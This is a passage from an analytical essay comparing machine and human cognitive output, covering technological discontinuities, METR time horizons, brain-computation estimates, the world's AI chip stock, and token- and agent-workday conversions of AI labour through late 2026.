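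Whether progress jumps also depends on how many ideas are missing. If human-level AI needs a hundred more breakthroughs of similar size, the last one will be a small step, but if it needs only two, the last could be enormous. If existing methods need only more computing power, there is no missing insight to cause a jump. AI Impacts considered the possibility that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm and found it weak as an argument for a jump, because people have invented many simple things and discontinuities have been rare.

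Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for a jump caused by finding a missing insight. For about a thousand years, explosives had ranged from about half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful, which the AI Impacts study counts as about 7,000 years of progress. Grace points out that a chain reaction needs a critical mass, so a bomb with half the necessary uranium is useless. But AI has so far been useful before reaching human level, since models well short of it already have more than a billion users.

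#### Reliability thresholds

Small improvements in reliability can also have large effects. If a job has 20 steps, any one mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 82%, and at 99.9% it finishes 98%. An employer who has to check everything might find the 95% agent worthless but be able to use the 99.9% agent in place of an employee.

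The change looks less abrupt when spread over time. If the error rate halved every four months, success on this job would take about nine months to rise from 36% to 82%. The length of job that the agent finishes half the time would grow steadily, from about 14 steps when each step succeeds 95% of the time to 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Real agents can also notice and correct mistakes, so long jobs are less likely to fail than the simple formula suggests. And the economy contains jobs of every length, with very different tolerance for failure, so agents would become reliable enough for them at different times. The total would jump only if agents became reliable enough for a great many jobs at once.

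A threshold once turned smooth progress into a jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ships were the fastest way across until 1919. Aeroplanes had steadily gained speed and range since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles that a crossing needed. The first one that could was about four times as fast as the best liner. By the AI Impacts method, this was a discontinuity of 351 years. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump, of about 500 years, in 1957. Grace suggests that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile jump, because a missile must travel very fast to coast across an ocean.

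Machine cognition would behave like those aeroplanes if it added nothing to the total until it could do a whole job unaided. All the speed and the number of copies that had built up by then would enter the total at once. AI Impacts answers that people can usually combine an incomplete machine with a human. Cars won't suddenly get better at finding their way when they drive themselves, because human drivers already use computers for navigation. AI Impacts concedes that this answer doesn't cover every case. A computer that reacts very fast but can't drive safely can't make a human driver react faster.

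Economics gives a reason to expect value for money to improve more smoothly than technical measures. If crossing some threshold would make a product a hundred times more useful, companies will pay up to about a hundred times more to cross it early. The technical measure may then leap while value for money barely changes. AI Impacts offers this as a theory with little support, though nuclear weapons fit it, since the first ones were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

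### How often technologies jump

The AI Impacts team looked for discontinuities in 38 trends, from bridge lengths to deaths from syphilis. Twenty trends (53%) had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Twelve (32%) had at least one that was robust and equal to more than a century of progress. Ten events caused all of these, including the atomic bomb, the aeroplane, the missile, the Great Eastern, an Egyptian pyramid and the first transatlantic telegraph cable.

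The 32% is best read as a loose upper bound, because the team chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate attempt to estimate the base rate, raised a similar problem there. A broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, so a jump in one is little evidence about the rest. The AI Impacts study found about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years of each trend. That would suggest roughly a 1% chance per decade for a given trend, but most discontinuities, counting all sizes, happened after 1800, so the modern rate is probably higher.

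Discontinuities were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. Sixteen trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Six trends in how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3, and none of those discontinuities exceeded a century of progress at the previous rate. A worldwide total of useful thinking is closer to the second group. Its closest match in the study may be the number of books produced in Western Europe. The printing press produced no clear break in that trend, but the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

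The study covered only two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither jumped ten years ahead of its trend. Chess progress was so even that a point four years ahead of trend stood out to Grace. These two trends are weak evidence against the idea that AI is especially prone to jumps.

Grace also noticed that sharp changes in growth rate tended to coincide with discontinuities. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a discontinuity. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

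### Signs of a break in 2025 and 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the measure that people most often examine for breaks in trend, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model is expected to complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The tasks are mostly software problems.

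Time horizons began to grow faster in about 2023 or 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that they doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days from 2023 on, or about 3.6-fold and 7-fold growth a year, respectively. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated still faster recent growth and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

A possible break from the trend then appeared early in 2026, with two Anthropic models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an earlier guess that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within the first few months, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Todd found this slightly above the trend but well within the margin of error. At 80% success, the model was on or just below the trend. Claude Mythos followed two months later. METR had not yet measured it, but Todd inferred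 a 50% horizon of around 40 hours from Anthropic's own index of test scores. That is longer than any task in METR's set, and it would mean about six months of progress in two months.

It would also put Mythos four months ahead of trend, whereas AI Impacts requires a lead of ten years for even a moderate discontinuity. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, with Anthropic catching up after a lag, or an unusually large training run that the company couldn't keep repeating.

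Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale, gives a similar picture. Its trend steepened in early 2024, and outside estimates placed Mythos roughly on that faster trend. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, higher than the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have predicted.

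The evidence for another change of pace is stronger. METR spent much of the autumn examining Anthropic's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on its index as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3. METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research. It warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

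The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the released models alone are consistent with one step up at Mythos and no other change. Adding the unreleased models makes progress look like a general acceleration. At double speed, a company gains one extra year of progress for every year that passes, which bends the growth curve rather than making it jump. Such a bend still matters a good deal for the sum of H and M, because doubling the machine growth rate, for example from 5-fold to 25-fold a year, halves the time machines take to go from 10% of the total to 90%.

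All of this assumes that equal multiples of human working time are equal steps in ability, and they may not be. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models had passed the 30-minute mark by early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up since 2023 may come from crossing this easier range. Long horizons are also hard to measure, because few tasks are long enough to test the newest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

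Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's tests, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the popular forecasts implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

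A very rough fit to those four numbers gives OpenAI a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. That is far below the 12 hours estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tests. But the growth rate is about fivefold a year, not much slower than METR's trend since 2023. On this evidence, the benchmarks may exaggerate the amount of work machines can do more than they exaggerate its growth rate.

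## Counting the world's computers in human brains

Test scores and time horizons measure what AI systems can do. An older method compares only processing, dividing the computing power of the world's AI chips by that of one human brain to get a number of brain-equivalents. Kurzweil's forecast rested on this calculation, and Musk seems to have something similar in mind when he talks about compute and wattage. Analysts know the chips' total computing power to within a factor of about two, but nobody knows a brain's to within a factor of a thousand.

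### How much computing a brain does

Joseph Carlsmith wrote a long report on this question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises the work.

The method Carlsmith trusts most is to count the signals passed between neurons. A neuron signals by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, down a branching fibre that ends at synapses, its junctions with other neurons. A brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, which is slower than many other estimates assume. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.

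A computer model must then calculate how each arriving spike affects the receiving neuron, which takes about one operation in simple models. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which brings the range to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which is also 10^13 to 10^17 for the whole brain. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range. The brain also has other signals, many of them chemical, but most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, so he guesses that they add little to the computation needed, even if they matter a good deal to thought.

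The true figure could lie outside this range. One very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for a brain. But many neurons may do much the same thing as their neighbours, in which case a model doesn't need to simulate each one. Carlsmith finds the arguments for smaller numbers more convincing than those for larger ones.

Another approach starts from a piece of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the sheet of neural tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations a second. He assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. But the retina does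 more than Moravec assumed (it can anticipate motion, for example). Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 for the brain, entirely above Moravec's range.

The computing power of the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, is also hard to estimate. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^9 operations to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate. If the visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons, scaling up by neuron count alone gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is almost certainly too low, because the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and the networks Carlsmith looked at made mistakes that people don't.

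Physics limits how much computing a brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and at room temperature one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one floating-point operation for each bit the brain erases, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match it. If the brain wastes energy, as every known computer does, matching it would take much less computing power.

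Carlsmith discusses the remaining method, communication, only briefly. Supercomputer designers measure communication in traversed edges per second, the number of links a machine can follow each second while searching a large network. If a spike arriving at a synapse counts as following one link, Carlsmith's figures imply that a brain follows 10^13 to 10^15 links per second. Converting this to FLOP/s requires a ratio between links followed and arithmetic operations, and that ratio varies between computer designs.

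Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for any task a brain can do, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

These figures are budgets that would probably be big enough, and Carlsmith warns against treating them as "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain". He compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would do the same job, but the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to has no clear answer until someone says what the comparison is for. He sorts the possible meanings of "equivalent" into four groups and finds problems with all of them.

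Earlier estimates varied even more. *What if you turned the world’s hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016) used published estimates ranging from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25, with a median of 10^18.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, mainly from company accounts and analysts' reports. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The group's later count gives 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, that comes to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

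The count covers only specialised AI chips, so it leaves out phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, but this hardly matters because so many of the chips are new. The choice of precision matters more. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, almost 2 × 10^15 operations a second for an H100. If 8 bits are precise enough to stand in for a synapse, all the machine totals below should be doubled.

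Buyers also need time to install their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million chips were running at the end of 2025. If that delay is three months, all of them would have been running by the end of March 2026.

The stock of computing power is the sum of all past sales, so its growth rate lags behind that of sales. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The stock tripled in 2025, when new installations grew 2.7-fold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will settle at the same rate. The 2.6-fold rise mentioned earlier, from about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025 to what must have been about 31 million in mid-2026, is already close to that rate.

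It is doubtful that this pace can last. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. It argues that the leading developers can't keep quadrupling their computing power every year for long unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Even if spending stopped growing, the stock of computing power would still grow, because each year's chips would add to it and would be better than the previous year's.

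### How many brains that makes

The table takes the 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s that was running by March 2026 and divides it by five estimates of one brain's FLOP/s. It also gives the year when the chips would match the brains of all 8.2 billion people, at three rates of growth in the stock of chips. The fastest rate, 3.3-fold a year, is the average since 2022 according to Epoch AI. The middle rate is close to the current one, and the slowest is a hypothetical case in which the boom fades.

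| FLOP/s per brain | Brain-equivalents, March 2026 | Share of humanity | Parity at 3.3x a year | Parity at 2.5x | Parity at 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 billion | 24% | 2027 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 10^15 | 20 million | 0.24% | 2031 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 10^16 | 2 million | 0.024% | 2033 | 2035 | 2046 |
| 10^17 | 200,000 | 0.0024% | 2035 | 2037 | 2052 |
| 10^18 | 20,000 | 0.00024% | 2037 | 2040 | 2058 |

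January's figure of 15 million H100-equivalents lowers the number of brains in every row by a quarter, to 1.5 billion at 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, 15 million at 10^15 and 150,000 at 10^17.

At 2.5-fold growth a year, Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 spreads the possible date of parity over ten years, and Grace's full range, a factor of about 300 billion, would spread it over 29. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, parity at 10^17 comes 15 years later. For anyone who accepts Carlsmith's range, future chip spending therefore adds at least as much uncertainty to the date as the brain's computing power does.

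The estimates also differ on how far the surge has already progressed. If a brain needs only 10^13 FLOP/s, the combined processing of people and AI chips is currently growing by about 30% a year. If it needs 10^15, AI chips are adding less than 0.4% a year to the total, and at 10^17 their contribution is too small to notice.

The lowest estimate of a brain's speed, 10^13 FLOP/s, is hard to reconcile with everyday experience, because two billion additional minds working around the clock should have transformed the economy by now. Perhaps a brain does far more than 10^13 FLOP/s, or perhaps the chips do much less useful thinking than their speed would allow. Dividing the chips' total speed by a brain's speed doesn't show which explanation is right.

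#### Starting from electricity

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses a different method to convert computing into an equivalent number of human brains. It multiplies the power used for computing by the number of operations per joule, assumed to be 10^12 for AI hardware in 2026 after allowing for losses, and then divides by 10^16 FLOP/s per brain. The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the power they command.

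Data centres used about 47 gigawatts on average in 2024. Sharma assumes that 5–30% of their computing was AI work, which gives 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s. He converts this to between 10^5 and 10^7 brain-equivalents by assuming that a brain performs 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, but these inputs give a lower end of about 20,000. His 2030 estimate of 10^7 to 10^8 looks too high, because his central inputs give about 2.5 million, and even assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain raises that only to 25 million. Sharma calls all these figures "physical-capacity ceilings, not realised cognitive throughput".

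The paper is more useful as a check on the later dates in the table. At 10^12 operations per joule, matching humanity would take 82 gigawatts if each brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s. That is less than the roughly 110 gigawatts the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use in 2030. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, it would take about 8,000 gigawatts, or some 40% of all the energy people now use, and at 10^17 about 40 times all that energy. So parity in the 2030s requires either a low figure for the brain or much more efficient chips. Chips are getting more efficient, but the smooth curves behind the table rest on the assumption that they will improve fast enough.

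Machines are much closer to parity with human brains in power use than in estimated processing. At 20 watts each, all the world's brains together run on about 164 gigawatts. Data centres used more than a quarter as much in 2024, and on the agency's projection they will use about two thirds as much by 2030. On Sharma's figures, a brain does between 50 and 5,000 times as much processing per joule as AI hardware, so the smaller gap in power use mostly reflects the hardware's inefficiency.

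#### What the answer was in 2016

Grace asked what would happen if someone turned all the world's computers into minds as efficient as human brains. She estimated the world's hardware at between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Using the median estimate of a brain's computing power, that would make "about a hundred or a thousand extra brains", roughly the number of people a large company could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year. Even the lowest estimate gave fewer than 100 million. She thought this would matter a lot but wouldn't overwhelm everything else going on in the world.

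Her main projection assumed that computing hardware would grow 25% a year. Under the estimates she found most plausible, its total capacity would still be below that of all human brains after fifty years. She told readers not to trust the projection, and growth has been faster. At 25% a year, all the world's hardware would have reached between 1.7 × 10^21 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s by March 2026, but AI chips alone had reached 2 × 10^22 by then.

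At Grace's median estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, today's AI chips have the computing power of only about 20,000 human brains. The table's figure of 20 million uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 for the same chips. Changing the brain estimate therefore multiplies the answer by 1,000, while AI chips now have at most about 100 times the computing power that Grace estimated for all the world's computers in 2016.

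### What the chips are doing

Many of the world's AI chips are used for tasks that have little to do with anything like a human mind, such as selecting advertisements and posts for social media feeds, or work on biology, robotics or video. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. Its central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than half of the AI computing power that was probably running worldwide.

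Much of that goes to research and training. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for inference and the rest for research and training. If the other four did the same, about 3 million H100-equivalents were running finished models for users.

Those chips also run well below their rated speed, mostly because of memory. To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory, and it can multiply far faster than it can fetch. Nvidia's B200 reads about 8 trillion bytes a second, or 4 trillion 16-bit numbers. If it served a single user and did one multiplication and one addition with each number, it would perform 8 × 10^12 operations a second, which is less than half a percent of the roughly 2 × 10^15 it can do. Companies raise this share by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each number it fetches for several users. But each user's conversation also takes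 up memory, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so a lack of customers is probably not the problem.

If the chips serving users average 10% of their rated speed, 3 million H100-equivalents do the work of 300,000 running at full speed, or 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That equals 30 million human brains if a brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, 300,000 if it performs 10^15, and 3,000 if it performs 10^17. Using the 10^15 estimate, the total would be 150,000 brains if the chips averaged 5% of their rated speed and 900,000 if they averaged 30%.

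The adjustments for use and speed cut the count to about a 65th of the figure in the table. If the same fraction applied every year, parity would come about four and a half years later at 2.5-fold annual growth. The adjustments are probably too large, since other companies also run language models and developers could switch training chips to inference. They also hold machines to a stricter standard than people, whose brains are counted as working full-time even while they sleep.

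### Memory and links between chips

FLOP/s is also a poor guide to how well a chip runs models. Epoch AI cautions that chips differ in memory and software as well as speed, so an H100-equivalent of one type of chip may be more useful than the same amount of another. Converting to H100-equivalents works best for training, which depends mostly on raw speed.

For inference, the Epoch AI index mentioned earlier models how many requests a chip can handle when running agents. Each modeled request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, gives some of the results. Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 on this index, a far bigger advantage than it has in rated speed. Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, supply about half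 of the world's rated AI computing power but 73% of its capacity for running agents.

That is why capacity for agents has grown so much faster than rated computing power. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow, because Nvidia's next generation of chips should bring only about a 2.2-fold gain per chip. The index is a calculation of what hardware could do. When Epoch AI checked it against a real language model, Kimi K3, the GB300 produced about half the predicted output.

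A brain has much less of this problem. Its synapses both store what it has learned and take part in the processing, so it doesn't have to move its memories to a separate processor before using them. Two systems with the same FLOP/s can therefore differ greatly in how much of that speed they can use.

### Software, and the rest of the brain's work

Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. Depending on the software, 20 million brains' worth of chips could produce no human-level thought at all or, if the software were better than evolution's, more than 20 million brains' worth. The model with 3 trillion numbers in the earlier copying example would need about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s to write ten tokens a second, a seventeenth of Carlsmith's figure. If such a model could do a person's job, the chips could support 17 workers for every brain-equivalent.

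Yearly gains in software efficiency don't change the number of brain-equivalents, because they don't change the chips' total FLOP/s. A sudden leap in software of the kind discussed earlier is the most likely way for total intelligence to jump, but it wouldn't change this number either.

The brain uses much of its capacity for tasks other than office work, such as keeping the body breathing and upright, moving the limbs and interpreting what the eyes see. About four fifths of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. An AI system that does accounts doesn't need to coordinate movement. If only a tenth of a brain's processing goes into the kind of thinking that a machine would replace, the machine count should be ten times higher, and parity would come two and a half years sooner at 2.5-fold annual growth.

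The right fraction is hard to determine because the brain doesn't keep these jobs neatly separate. Carlsmith reports that neuroscientists have moved away from the idea that each region of the cortex specialises in one task, and that vision seems closely tied to judgements about what matters in a scene and what one could do with the objects in it. An architect picturing a staircase may well use much of the same brain tissue as someone walking down one.

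## Counting machine work in tokens, tasks and hours

Counting useful work requires a conversion rate between what a model produces and what a person gets done in a day, but it doesn't depend on how fast a brain computes. The rates people have tried so far differ by a factor of 30 or more.

In October 2025, Epoch AI used two such rates to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the hardware it already had. One digital worker is the amount of machine work that would replace one person's working day, counting only tasks that AI can do.

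### How many workers OpenAI could run

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models wrote each day, and did so in two ways:

- OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used some 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. At 5% to 30% of rated speed, these could perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, the company's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.
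- ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch AI projected 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again from businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Google reported processing 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day. Google's figure probably includes input text, so the two numbers agree less closely than they appear to. Nineteen trillion is about twice the round figure that Altman supposed two months later for one AI company.

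The first way to convert tokens into workers uses the speed of human thought. People think far more than they say or write, so Epoch AI used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute. Over eight hours, that makes about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, 19 trillion tokens are equivalent to about 80 million workers.

The second rate comes from METR's tests, in which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

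For programming, GPT-5 seems to use 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person's thoughts would fill. But Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. With the same 19 trillion tokens, OpenAI could therefore do the work of many more translators than programmers.

Epoch AI's combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. That median is near the middle of the task-based range, so the thinking-speed method seems to have mainly affected the top of the interval. Seven million is over three times the staff of the world's largest employer and perhaps 700 times the combined staff of the leading AI developers, but about 0.2% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers.

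#### The same hardware counted in brains

Epoch AI compared its estimate of 7 million with the brain-based method. Spread over a day, 10^25 operations are about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 116,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but dividing 7 million by either number gives a ratio of 60 to 70.

Part of that gap arises because the brain-based figure assumes a brain that runs around the clock, while a human-equivalent worker works eight hours a day. Counting every eight hours of brain time as one worker's day raises the brain-based figure from 116,000 to about 350,000 and shrinks the gap to a factor of 20. The remaining gap would vanish if a brain needed 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is well inside Carlsmith's range. The two methods therefore don't contradict each other, but ranges this wide make a contradiction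 unlikely in any case.

### Tokens per workday in 2026

Newer models have changed the exchange rate again. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives results for agents on 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. Dividing each agent's total tokens and running time by the number of tasks it passed charges the failures to the successes:

| Model | Tasks passed | Output tokens per pass | Running time per pass |
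|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56 | 182,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 53 | 160,000 | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53 | 406,000 | 3.3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52 | 98,000 | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 51 | 108,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Hunyuan Hy4 | 50 | 392,000 | 2.1 hours |

Opus 5.5 passed one more task than GPT-6 Astra, but it wrote four times as many tokens and ran for twice as long. Some of the difference comes from the settings and the software around each model. Someone who counted tokens would still credit Opus 5.5 with four times as much work.

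The effect of these numbers on Epoch AI's estimate depends on how long a person would need for one of the tasks. If each takes an hour, a human workday equals 0.8 to 3.2 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens equal the work of 6 to 24 million people, much as before. If each takes a full day, the same tokens equal the work of 47 to 194 million. The tasks are supposed to be long, so an hour is probably too short, and the 2025 median may now be several times too low.

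The number of tokens has grown too. If OpenAI's hardware for running models grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 2.6-fold a year, its daily output would have reached about 50 trillion tokens by October 2026. All the worker estimates above would then rise in proportion.

### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

Running time is easier to measure than tasks done. In September 2026, OpenAI published a count of the hours that all coding agents in its own research organisation spend running, including helpers that other agents start. Every eight hours counts as one agent-workday. Before June, there were fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. The ratio was 5.7 in October, an elevenfold rise from an earlier 0.5, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the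 Russian site ixbt.com.

In the summer of 2026, machines in this one organisation began running for more hours than people worked. But Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that the August figure means 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, which doesn't amount to three extra researchers.

Much of the total comes from agents running in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June the top 1% of daily users in the company were already regularly using more than 60 agent-hours a day. If four agents each spend an hour on the same bug and the researcher keeps only one of the fixes, the count still goes up by four hours.

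A count in hours also depends on how fast the agent works. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that writes tokens up to 2.5 times as fast, at twice the price. An agent that spent all its time writing could finish the same job in 40% of the hours, so a company that switched to fast mode could report up to 60% fewer agent-workdays for the same work.

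Some work also takes a lot of running time but replaces little human time. OpenAI's agents succeed most often at monitoring training runs (79% of attempts), a use that has grown notably this year. An agent that watches a run all night is counted as working a full day, even though a person might have checked the graphs only a couple of times before bed. Agents do much worse at writing code for the systems that run models (25%) and at launching training runs (35%).

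People still do part of the work counted as the agents'. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The October success rates given earlier suggest that agents need less help than before, but most attempts at half-day tasks still don't succeed without it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to fix.

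The success rates may also be too high, because an AI system classifies the tasks. OpenAI limits it to tasks whose outcome it can establish, which should help. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compared an automated judge with human judges on a different kind of work, and found that it overstated the success of two new models by factors of 2.3 and 2.9, although it had been accurate for the older models on which its developers had calibrated it.

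#### What the agents are worth to their users

An OpenAI survey provides a rough way to convert running time into human-equivalent work. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. OpenAI reported in November that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

If the answers are right and a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without. The agents therefore add the equivalent of two thirds of a person for each person who stays, about an eighth of the 5.7 agent-workdays that the running-time count gives for October.

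The calculation is weak evidence, because nobody in the survey had to lose colleagues and a team asked to shrink would presumably let its least productive members go first. Still, two thirds seems a more believable figure than 5.7 for what agents currently add to a researcher's work. If that figure is right, machines had not reached parity even in the organisation that used them most intensively.

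### How much of the work machines can do

Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers applies only to "the tasks that AIs are able to perform today". Seven million workers who can all do the same few things would add much less to the world's mental work than 7 million people with ordinary skills.

The best measure of this limit is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 paid freelance projects, mostly from the platform Upwork, including 3D product models, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The projects took people a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5, and were worth about $144,000 in total. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three human evaluators then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

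In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of them. By July 2026, the record was 15.8%. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* reproduces a ranking of 10 November in which Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, or 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra had 20.8%.

Part of the increase comes from better testing. In the first round, agents had an hour per project and little of the necessary software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise the first one's work. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the main improvements to the test's software and time limit. Most of the rise since then must be due to the models and the agent software that comes with them.

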